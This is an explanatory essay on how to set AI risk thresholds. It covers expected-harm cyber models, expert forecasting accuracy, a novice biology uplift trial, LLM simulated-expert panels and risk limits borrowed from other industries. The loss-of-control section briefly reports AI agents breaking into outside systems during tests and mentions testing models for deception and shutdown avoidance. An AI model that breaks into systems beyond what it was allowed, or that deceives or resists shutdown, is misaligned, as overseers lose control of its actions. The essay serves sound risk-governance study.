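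Some answers also looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Organisers could catch such answers automatically and ask the experts whether they meant them.

SaferAI argues that expected harm is a more concrete basis for consensus than capability thresholds, which is almost the opposite of the usual case for testing. Its models show experts exactly where they disagree, and estimating harm in dollars lets them compare different risks. But the panel's disagreement about quantities suggests that people will find it harder to agree on expected harm than on whether a model solved a puzzle. The researchers also advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

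### One minimum for every company

Capability thresholds are also less useful when each company sets its own. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI rated its model "High" for cyber risk, added safeguards and set up a programme to give trusted users access. Anthropic's safety policy no longer had a cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview's higher success rate did not trigger any requirements under it.

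Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose common minimum thresholds, which companies could make stricter for themselves. For misuse, they start from expected harm:

$$E[H]=N\times P\times h$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm from each success. They add up the extra harm from ten types of cyberattack, assuming that anyone can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. These are four of the ten:

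| Type of attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for login details | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |
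| All ten types | | | | $67.9 billion |

Very little of this was measured. The 60% is Mythos Preview's success rate in the simulated attack. The starting total of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage comes from an outside study, which gives a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose how to divide that total among the ten types, how many attempts AI would add, and most of the success rates. They describe these values as illustrative.

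Even the 60% is doubtful as an estimate of real attacks. Using SaferAI's ransomware figures, Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of completing each stage of an attack and get 8.4%. That figure would lower the estimated extra harm from ransomware against large companies from $12 billion to $1.7 billion. They acknowledge the sevenfold gap but don't resolve it.

Some of the simplifications make the total too high and others make it too low. The calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders. If that help prevented three-quarters of the added low-skill crime, the total could fall to about $31 billion. But the calculation also counts only extra attempts. If AI raised the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, that alone would add $16 billion.

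The total for public access still exceeds Anterola and colleagues' reference level of $1 billion a year, even if they start from the lowest estimate of cybercrime damage, $500 billion. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of that estimate, so almost any popular tool that made criminals slightly more productive would exceed it. They took the $1 billion figure from a state law that applies it to a single incident, whereas most of their total comes from millions of small frauds.

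Restricting access to trusted users lowers the estimate to $0.32 billion, below the reference level. That estimate depends on assumptions about how well a company can keep criminals out. If three or four times as much misuse got through, the estimate would exceed $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the figure as a target for auditors to check. To stay below $1 billion, a company would have to cut misuse to about 1.5% of what public access would allow.

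Under the proposed cyber threshold, a company would have to add safeguards if its model completed the simulated network attack even once in a test with fixed software and a fixed computing budget. Anterola and colleagues say this rule would stand even if the dollar figures changed, because no model had completed the attack before April 2026. They also propose higher thresholds for finding software flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended systems.

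The harm model gives little support for putting the first threshold there. For an AI model that never completes the attack, the estimated harm is still $49.9 billion a year, nearly 50 times the reference level. Most of the estimated harm comes from phishing, fraud and other low-skill crime, which the test doesn't measure. A regulator who trusted the harm model would set the limit much lower. Choosing this test without trusting the harm model would require some other reason.

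The pass mark also needs revision. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't trigger the rule. But with the method they chose, a single success is always enough to trigger it. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50, so the threshold effectively depends on the number of attempts.

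### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but don't produce a figure. Cybercrime happens constantly, so analysts can at least compare their assumptions with crime surveys and company records. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody can test experts' estimates of how often people would try, how often they would succeed or how many would die.

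Biology also has no equivalent of the simulated network attack, a test that outsiders can run and that covers an attack from beginning to end. Existing biology tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, while the greatest obstacles are often physical, such as obtaining materials and handling them skilfully. Anthropic has run trials closer to the whole process, but other organisations can't repeat them. People using its Opus 4 model scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. For Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. The trials were small, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 could easily be due to chance.

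Anterola and colleagues suggest a future threshold based on how much AI multiplies the chance of a successful attack. They would count only improvements at the physical and practical stages, arguing that help with planning makes little difference while those stages remain so hard. Planning help does add little to the absolute risk in that case, but it can still multiply the chance of success. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of making a workable plan and then a one in 10,000 chance of carrying it out. If AI makes a workable plan certain, the overall chance doubles from one in 20,000 to one in 10,000. Planning help can have little effect on this ratio only when attackers can already plan well without the model.

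For AI that automates AI research, they set a threshold on the rate of progress instead of estimating harm. The threshold is five times the earlier rate for at least three months, measured with an index of test scores. They calculate that Mythos Preview represented progress at 2.66 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate, provided that automation plausibly explains much of it. A company could therefore progress at 2.66 times the earlier rate for years without reaching the common minimum of five times, even though it would meet the rate condition in Anthropic's rule.

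### Updating the estimate with a Bayesian network

The assumed values in these models would matter less if analysts could steadily replace them with evidence. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend Bayesian networks for this in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which ones affect the probabilities of others. When someone enters a new fact, software updates the probabilities of the rest. SaferAI's cyber models are already Bayesian networks.

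Take a network with three nodes: whether a model can carry out a complete attack, whether it passes a test, and whether criminals using it do more than $1 billion of damage in a year. Analysts start with a 20% chance that the model has the ability. A model with the ability passes 80% of the time, and one without it passes 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability becomes

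$$\frac{0.2\times0.8}{0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.1}\approx 67\%$$

Suppose the chance of $1 billion in damage is 30% if the model has the ability and 5% if it doesn't. Before the test, the overall estimate is 10%. It rises to about 22% if the model passes and falls to about 6% if it fails. With a risk threshold of 15%, the company would need more safeguards only if the model passed, and anyone who disagreed could point to the probability they would change.

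Jackson and colleagues favour this approach partly because they found faults in companies' cyber thresholds. Many thresholds include undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant", or don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. Some companies compare a new model with earlier AI systems, so the accepted level of danger can rise with each release. A few thresholds are more precise. Magic, an AI company, set one of its thresholds at a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker must spend to find new software flaws.

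They also think companies focus too much on spectacular new abilities. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding tool to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. A threshold for attacks on the best-defended systems could miss crimes like this, while a network could include several kinds of attack.

They also complain that companies treat thresholds as yes-or-no cut-offs and ignore probabilities. This is less convincing, because a clear cut-off lets people with different views of the risk accept the same rule. A regulator could use the network to choose the cut-off and still give companies a simple pass-or-fail test.

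When data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues would count an expert's opinion as a certain number of observations, with a larger number for more confident experts. Suppose an expert thinks that 30% of some type of attack will succeed, and the analyst counts this as ten observations. If researchers then watch 40 attempts and four succeed, the estimate becomes (3 + 4) / (10 + 40), or 14%. If the analyst had counted the opinion as 100 observations because the expert was confident, the estimate would still be 24%. In Cooke's studies, many confident experts were inaccurate, so it would be safer to base the weights on experts' answers to calibration questions, if someone can write good ones about AI.

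## Whether AI experts can be tested in advance

Calibration questions about AI are easy to write. An organiser can ask experts what the next model will score on a hacking test, or how many novices will succeed at a laboratory task, and learn the answers within months. But performance weighting also requires that experts who are more accurate on these questions tend to be more accurate on the target question. In most fields researchers assume this is true because the calibration and target questions are about similar things. A question about next year's test scores has much less in common with one about human extinction by 2100.

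### Thirty-eight answers from the 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament on existential risk offers the best evidence on this, because the same people made both short-range and long-range forecasts. By mid-2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of its 172 questions, on subjects including AI, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

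AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
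| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts seem to deserve more weight on AI, but it's hard to say how much more. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts' forecasts would fit the results about 65 times better than the superforecasters'. But all four outcomes reflect the same fact, that AI improved faster than most people expected, and anyone who missed that was likely to do badly on every question. If we count the four as a single question, the experts' forecasts fit only two to four times better. The classical model's accuracy score also assumes independent answers, so ten calibration questions about AI progress might provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

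On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate because they expected less change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000. The choice of calibration questions could therefore determine which group scores better.

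Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. The rules are no help with a first catastrophe, since a rule that assumes no change will always predict that there won't be one.

On these questions, taking the median of the participants' forecasts helped far more than picking the better group would have. It improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. But even the medians didn't beat the trend rule, and there is only weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule.

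### Short-range accuracy and extinction risk

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A little algebra shows what this does to a performance-weighted estimate of extinction risk. If *xᵢ* is the estimate of expert *i*, *wᵢ* is that expert's weight, and the *N* weights add up to one, then

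$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i x_i=\bar{x}+N\,\mathrm{cov}(w,x)$$

where *x̄* is the plain average and the last term is *N* times the covariance between weights and estimates. If accuracy is unrelated to beliefs about extinction, the covariance is zero on average, and performance weighting should on average give the same answer as equal weighting.

In any particular panel, however, weighting experts by their test results could give a very different answer by luck, because it often puts all the weight on one or two people. Suppose nine experts put the risk at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 20%, for a plain average of about 2.1%. If one expert gets all the weight, and each is equally likely to be chosen, the weighted estimate has a 90% chance of being 0.1% and a 10% chance of being 20%. Lucky guesses about hydrogen prices could then determine whether the estimate is above or below a risk threshold of 1%.

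Skill at short-range forecasting may still be useful over longer periods. The institute measured whether accurate forecasters held different beliefs about long-run risk from less accurate ones, and nobody can yet check whose beliefs are right. Accurate forecasters might be better judges of extinction risk, but the two groups' medians would still be alike if the less accurate forecasters guessed too high as often as too low. The test could also have missed a modest link, because with 169 participants a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to count as significant, and scores from 38 questions are noisy.

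The result weakens some common arguments about whom to trust. A sceptic can't defend a low estimate of extinction risk just by pointing to the superforecasters' record, because participants with better records in this tournament didn't give lower estimates. Those who were better at predicting other people's forecasts did give lower ones, but this now looks like weaker evidence than it did in 2022. A worried expert can fairly say that AI progress surprised the experts less than it surprised the superforecasters. That matters where the disagreement is about the pace of progress, but four closely related results don't justify giving the experts much extra weight.

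Testing is still useful for excluding people who forecast badly on everything. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would fall in about the bottom 3% of participants. Organisers can also use test results to weight experts' estimates of near-term quantities in a risk model, such as how often a type of cyberattack will succeed next year, because those closely resemble the calibration questions.

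The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The institute's monthly panel is building up a larger set of questions, and many questions with near deadlines could show which experts consistently underestimate progress.

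### Forecasting a laboratory trial

One calibration question from biology is much closer to a real danger. In the summer of 2025 the non-profit organisation Active Site tested whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work of making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals but no instructions. The organisers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' usual safety filters removed.

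The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five people (6.6%) completed all three without AI, and four (5.2%) did so with AI.

Hong and colleagues calculate that so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some results suggested that AI helped a little. With AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% without it, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A fivefold improvement therefore looks unlikely for the models of mid-2025, but the data are compatible with no improvement or with a doubling.

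Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of each group that would complete all three tasks:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew most about the work but made the worst forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, so the differences between groups could be due to chance. The ranking also depends on what the organisers score. The virologists badly overestimated both success rates, but judging by their medians, they expected AI to multiply success by only 1.3, close to the later estimate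 of 1.4, while the superforecasters expected it to double success. An organiser who mainly wanted to know how much AI adds to the danger might have given the virologists more weight.

The same survey produced the 0.3% median estimate, mentioned earlier, for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial, judged on 12 questions with known answers, the median was 0.18%, and the middle half ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a range of more than 70-fold. Selecting the most accurate forecasters lowered the median but left them far apart. If a regulator set a threshold of 0.2% or 0.5%, several of these forecasters would be on each side of it.

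Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 best forecasters. These are small changes for people who had typically overestimated the AI group's success fivefold. But a trial of 2025 models is limited evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2028, and an outbreak also depends on many things besides laboratory skill.

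Respondents also said how a repeat of the trial would change their risk estimates. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success would only about double the estimated risk. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Their answers covered a notably narrower range in the second survey, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may have moved towards the group.

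In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5% to more than 17%, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. An expert could have predicted that result perfectly and still been badly wrong about laboratory results, so predictions about a written test would have been a poor substitute for predictions about the laboratory.

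Laboratory results are only a partial guide to a real attack. The organisers supplied the materials and simplified some of the tasks, which probably made success easier. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and a more determined person might get more out of the same models.

Repeating the trial would help with both problems, since new participants could use newer models and forecasters would face a new test. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), proposes running such trials every six months and recording forecasts beforehand. The first trial cost $1.9 million, which is small compared with the cost of developing a leading model. But it took four people more than a year to set up, and four new leading models came out while it was running.

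### Cyberattacks, biology and loss of control

The supply of good calibration questions differs greatly between types of AI risk:

| Type of risk | Answers that organisers can check | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Recorded attacks, hacking tests, simulated networks | Attacks far larger than any so far |
| Biological attacks | Laboratory trials, written tests | How many people would try, and how many would die |
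| Loss of control | Safety evaluations, incidents during testing | Whether a model would cause a catastrophe, and whether people could stop it |

Cyberattacks offer the most material for testing experts, because criminals carry them out every day. SaferAI's researchers could base their starting values in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* on threat data and past cases, then have a specialist review them. Organisers still have to choose questions with care. Estimates of the yearly damage from cybercrime, for example, vary tenfold, so that figure can't be used as a calibration question. It would be safer to ask how many attempts a particular model will need to break into a particular simulated network, because testers can count them.

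In biology, trials can test what novices can do, which is an important part of the risk. An organiser could use the results to weight experts on that part of a model like Righetti's, and weight them equally on the rest, such as how many people would attempt an attack. This avoids treating someone who understands laboratories as an authority on terrorists, but much of the estimate would still rest on untested judgment.

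Loss of control is the hardest risk to test experts on. Testers can observe whether a model deceives its users or tries to avoid shutdown, and ask experts to predict the results. Models have also caused real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Organisers could ask experts how many such cases companies will disclose in the next six months. The answer would depend partly on how many tests companies run and how openly they report, so an expert on corporate disclosure might do as well as an expert on AI.

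No loss of control has yet caused a catastrophe, so there is no evidence on whether people who predict small incidents well are also right about large ones. Nuclear engineers can break an unprecedented accident down into failures of pumps and valves, many of which have happened before. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this approach assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail, an assumption that fits language models in open-ended settings poorly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says the field still has to develop calibrated expert judgment and tested links between laboratory evaluations and real-world risk.

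### Language models as simulated experts

Human experts have time for perhaps 10 or 20 calibration questions. A language model can answer thousands, so organisers could measure its accuracy much more precisely. They could also rerun a panel of models whenever new evidence appeared.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested panels of five simulated experts, each the same model playing a different role, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The researchers took published results from three sets of hacking tests, hid one AI agent's success rate and asked the panel to estimate it from the other results. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points when using the average of the other agents. When the researchers removed the names of the agents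 and tests, the estimates became nearly useless, so the models were evidently drawing on what they knew about those agents.

The scores are impressive, but the task was fairly easy because the panel usually had to place one agent among others whose results it could see. On one set of tests, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than all the rest, which is the situation a regulator faces with each new leading model. On another set, part of the high correlation came from knowing that some types of task are easier than others, and the correlation within a single type was only about 0.7.

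The simulated experts also judged their own uncertainty poorly. Their ranges of plausible values contained the true answer only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. In SaferAI's ransomware study, their estimates differed from one another less than the human experts' estimates did. They sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help criminals less than a weaker one, which made no sense given the question.

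Lorenz and Fritz found that five roles played by one model don't amount to five experts. Before any discussion, different roles on the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart on average, compared with 4.8 points for the same role on different models. After one round of feedback, the first figure fell to 0.5 points and the second was still 4.4. If *N* experts have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of their average error is

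$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

If the error in each expert's estimate has variance σ², the error in the average of five independent experts' estimates has variance 0.2σ². If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, that rises to 0.92σ², which is hardly better than asking one expert. A panel of simulated experts should therefore use models from several companies, though even those models have learned from much of the same text.

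Comparisons with human panels are harder to interpret, because nobody knows the right answers. In a study of AI-assisted malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human group's by an average of 5 points, but the two human groups were nearly 17 points apart. Murray and colleagues also report that simulated cyber experts resembled only one of two human groups. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the 2019 ice-sheet study with two models, both models' median estimates for 2050 under high warming were about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm. The estimates tended to differ more for distant dates and extreme conditions, where a regulator would most need them.

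Language models now have a strong record on ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to compare improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoided this problem by using live human forecasters, and in spring 2026 its team of ten professionals beat the best bots only narrowly.

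A good record of forecasting elections and share prices doesn't show that an AI model or a superforecaster can estimate the risk of extinction well. Agreement between models and human experts isn't independent confirmation, because the models were trained on the experts' writing. If a regulator relied on a company's model to estimate AI risk, the company would have a reason to train it to produce low estimates.

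For now, simulated panels are probably most useful for finding faults in the questions before human experts spend weeks on them. In the ransomware study, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the size of a payment once a victim had agreed to pay. After Lorenz and Fritz found the misunderstanding in the models' written reasoning and reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

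## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

Even if all the experts agreed that AI had a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, a regulator would still have to decide whether that was too much. The size of a risk is a factual question, but how much of it to accept depends on what people value. Someone with an incurable illness might accept this risk for the chance of a cure, while a healthy neighbour might refuse it, without either being wrong about AI. A computer scientist knows more than most people about the size of the risk but has no special authority on how much of it others should accept.

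People who disagree about the facts can also agree on what to do. The 2023 project, for example, included sceptics who wanted strong action despite their low forecasts.

### How other industries chose their numbers

The US Federal Aviation Administration allows a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely no more than once in a billion flight-hours, as Koessler and colleagues report. Aviation regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and divided the total equally:

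$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

The figure of 100 was a round guess. The limit is less strict than it sounds, because it applies to each failure separately and airliners fly many hours. If one type of aircraft flew 10 million hours a year and had 100 possible failures of this kind, each exactly as likely as the limit allows, planes of that type would crash about once a year. The limit rests on the value judgment that new aircraft should be at least as safe as the old ones, which people were already willing to board.

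In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its safety goals for nuclear plants on everyday risks. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the chance of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the chance of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the chance of a fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the chance from all other causes. Americans had roughly a one in 2,000 chance each year of dying in an accident and a one in 500 chance of dying of cancer, so the goals limit the annual risks to about one in 2 million and one in 500,000.

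The comparison with everyday life makes these goals easy to explain, but it doesn't determine the 0.1% figure. The NRC wanted nuclear power to add no significant risk to people's lives, and it could have decided that 1% was also insignificant. In practice, its engineers mostly use simpler targets, such as keeping the yearly chance of severe reactor core damage below one in 10,000.

Britain sets two limits on risk, with a wide band between them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, published this scheme in 1988, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station asked it to explain what level of risk was tolerable.

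| Band | Yearly chance of death for a member of the public | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Keep reducing the risk until the next step would cost far more than it is worth |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Maintain the existing precautions |

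For workers, the upper limit is one in 1,000, about the level in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. The HSE set a limit ten times stricter for the public because other people impose the risk on them. It also distinguished "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People put up with a tolerable risk in return for some benefit, and expect the operator to keep working to reduce it.

In the middle band, operators must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a one in 50,000 yearly chance of death, or 0.02 expected deaths a year. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, removing the risk is worth £40,000 a year. The company would still have to pay for a safeguard costing £60,000 a year, because British law lets it refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It could probably refuse one that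 cost £1 million. Unlike a single cut-off, this rule gives companies a reason to improve even when they are well below the upper limit.

### Stricter limits for larger disasters

A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish between many small accidents and one huge one. Suppose 10,000 people each have a one in a million chance of dying each year. If they would die in separate accidents, one person dies every century on average. If a single explosion would kill all 10,000, there will probably be no deaths for hundreds of thousands of years, and then everyone will die at once. Each person's risk and the average number of deaths are the same in both cases, but regulators usually treat the explosion as worse.

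Aviation limits become 100 times stricter with each step in severity. A failure that might injure passengers is allowed at most once in 100,000 flight-hours, one that could kill a few people once in 10 million, and one that could destroy the aircraft once in a billion. For large accidents, the HSE advises that society should tolerate at most a one in 5,000 chance per year that a single major industrial activity kills 50 or more people at once.

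Analysts often extend a limit like this to larger accidents with a formula. If *F(N)* is the highest tolerable yearly chance of an accident that kills *N* or more people, then

$$F(N)=\frac{1}{5{,}000}\times\left(\frac{50}{N}\right)^{a}$$

The exponent *a* determines how quickly the limit tightens. If *a* is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely. If *a* is 2, as in Dutch guidelines for chemical plants, it must be 100 times less likely.

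| Deaths | Highest yearly chance if *a* = 1 | Highest yearly chance if *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

For an accident that kills a million people, the choice of exponent changes the limit 20,000-fold. Evidence about accidents can't show which exponent is right, because the exponent reflects how much worse people think it is to lose many lives at once.

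The same choices matter for AI. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01% and the AI experts' was 0.35%. Spread evenly over eight years, these are yearly chances of about one in 80,000 and one in 2,300. If such a catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of humanity, and everyone was equally likely to be a victim, each person's yearly chance of dying in it would be one in 800,000 or one in 23,000. Here is how both estimates compare with three borrowed limits:

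| Borrowed limit | Highest yearly chance | Superforecasters' estimate | AI experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British upper limit for one person | 1 in 10,000 | Below the limit | Below the limit |
| US nuclear goal for one person (prompt death) | 1 in 2 million | 2.5 times the limit | 88 times the limit |
| British limit for large accidents, extended to 800 million deaths with *a* = 1 | 1 in 80 billion | 1 million times the limit | 35 million times the limit |

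The two groups' estimates of the risk differ 35-fold, but both fall in Britain's tolerable band for individuals and both exceed the other two limits. In this example, then, the outcome depends on which limit the regulator chooses, whichever group it believes.

The last limit shouldn't be taken too literally, since the HSE wrote its advice for industrial sites, not threats to the whole world. Asteroids at least a kilometre wide hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, so a limit of one in 80 billion would require AI to pose far less risk than nature does. But a limit on individual risk alone seems too weak, because it treats the sudden loss of 800 million people as no worse than the same number of deaths spread over centuries.

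### Borrowing these limits for AI

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held a discussion on AI thresholds. It included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, research groups and the EU's AI Office. According to the OECD's account, some participants doubted that regulators could set limits for AI similar to those in nuclear power and aviation, because AI is new and keeps changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and the same system has many uses. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

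The objection is a good one when it comes to choosing a limit. A government could decide today that it won't accept more than a one in a million yearly chance of a catastrophe, without any data on how often AI fails. But it needs data to judge whether a model meets the limit. The participants also observed that a threshold is useful only if someone can assess a system against it. This is harder for AI than it was for aviation or nuclear power, because aviation regulators had years of accident records and nuclear engineers could at least test pumps and valves.

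AI has so many uses that there is no obvious unit for limiting its risk. Aviation's limit is per flight-hour, and the NRC's goals apply to the people around each plant, but the same AI model may write software for one customer and answer medical questions for another. If a government allowed each model a one in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and 50 such models were in use, the total chance would be about one in 2,000, assuming the risks were independent. Keeping the total at one in 100,000 would limit each model to a one in 5 million chance. Aviation's method of choosing a tolerable total first, then dividing it among the things that could go wrong, may therefore be more useful for AI than its specific limit. Governments would also have to agree on how to share the total between countries, which aircraft designers did not have to do when dividing theirs among 100 possible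 failures.

The benefits of AI are an argument for a looser limit. Suppose a model has a one in 100,000 chance each year of killing 800 million people, which is 8,000 expected deaths a year, and its medical discoveries save 50,000 lives a year. A simple comparison of expected deaths and lives saved favours using it. A limit copied from aviation might forbid it, because aviation regulators never had to weigh lives saved by medical discoveries.

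But expected deaths leave out much of what people object to. The 800 million would include many who had gained nothing from the model and had no say in its release. A catastrophe might also be impossible to recover from. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and regulators can ground the rest of the fleet, so people die when a limit is too loose, but the limit can then be tightened. After human extinction, nobody would be left to correct the limit, and future generations would never exist. This seems a strong reason to limit the risk of AI's worst outcomes more strictly than the benefits alone would justify, though it doesn't determine how much more strictly.

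The participants also warned against applying one standard to every danger, because the evidence differs so much between an established problem like cybercrime and a new one like AI systems that act on their own. They acknowledged that any threshold contains value judgments and that putting it in numbers can hide them. For example, "one in a billion" sounds like an engineering result, but it came from a decision to be no worse than the past.

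### What 166 experts thought

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts who should make these judgments. The researchers came from the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They invited 379 experts in the autumn of 2024, mostly from the OECD's own network, and 166 took part. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These were the average ratings for who should set thresholds:

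| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The last of these had the lowest rating of all 98 statements. The respondents' other answers probably show their main reason. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). The highest-rated statement was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

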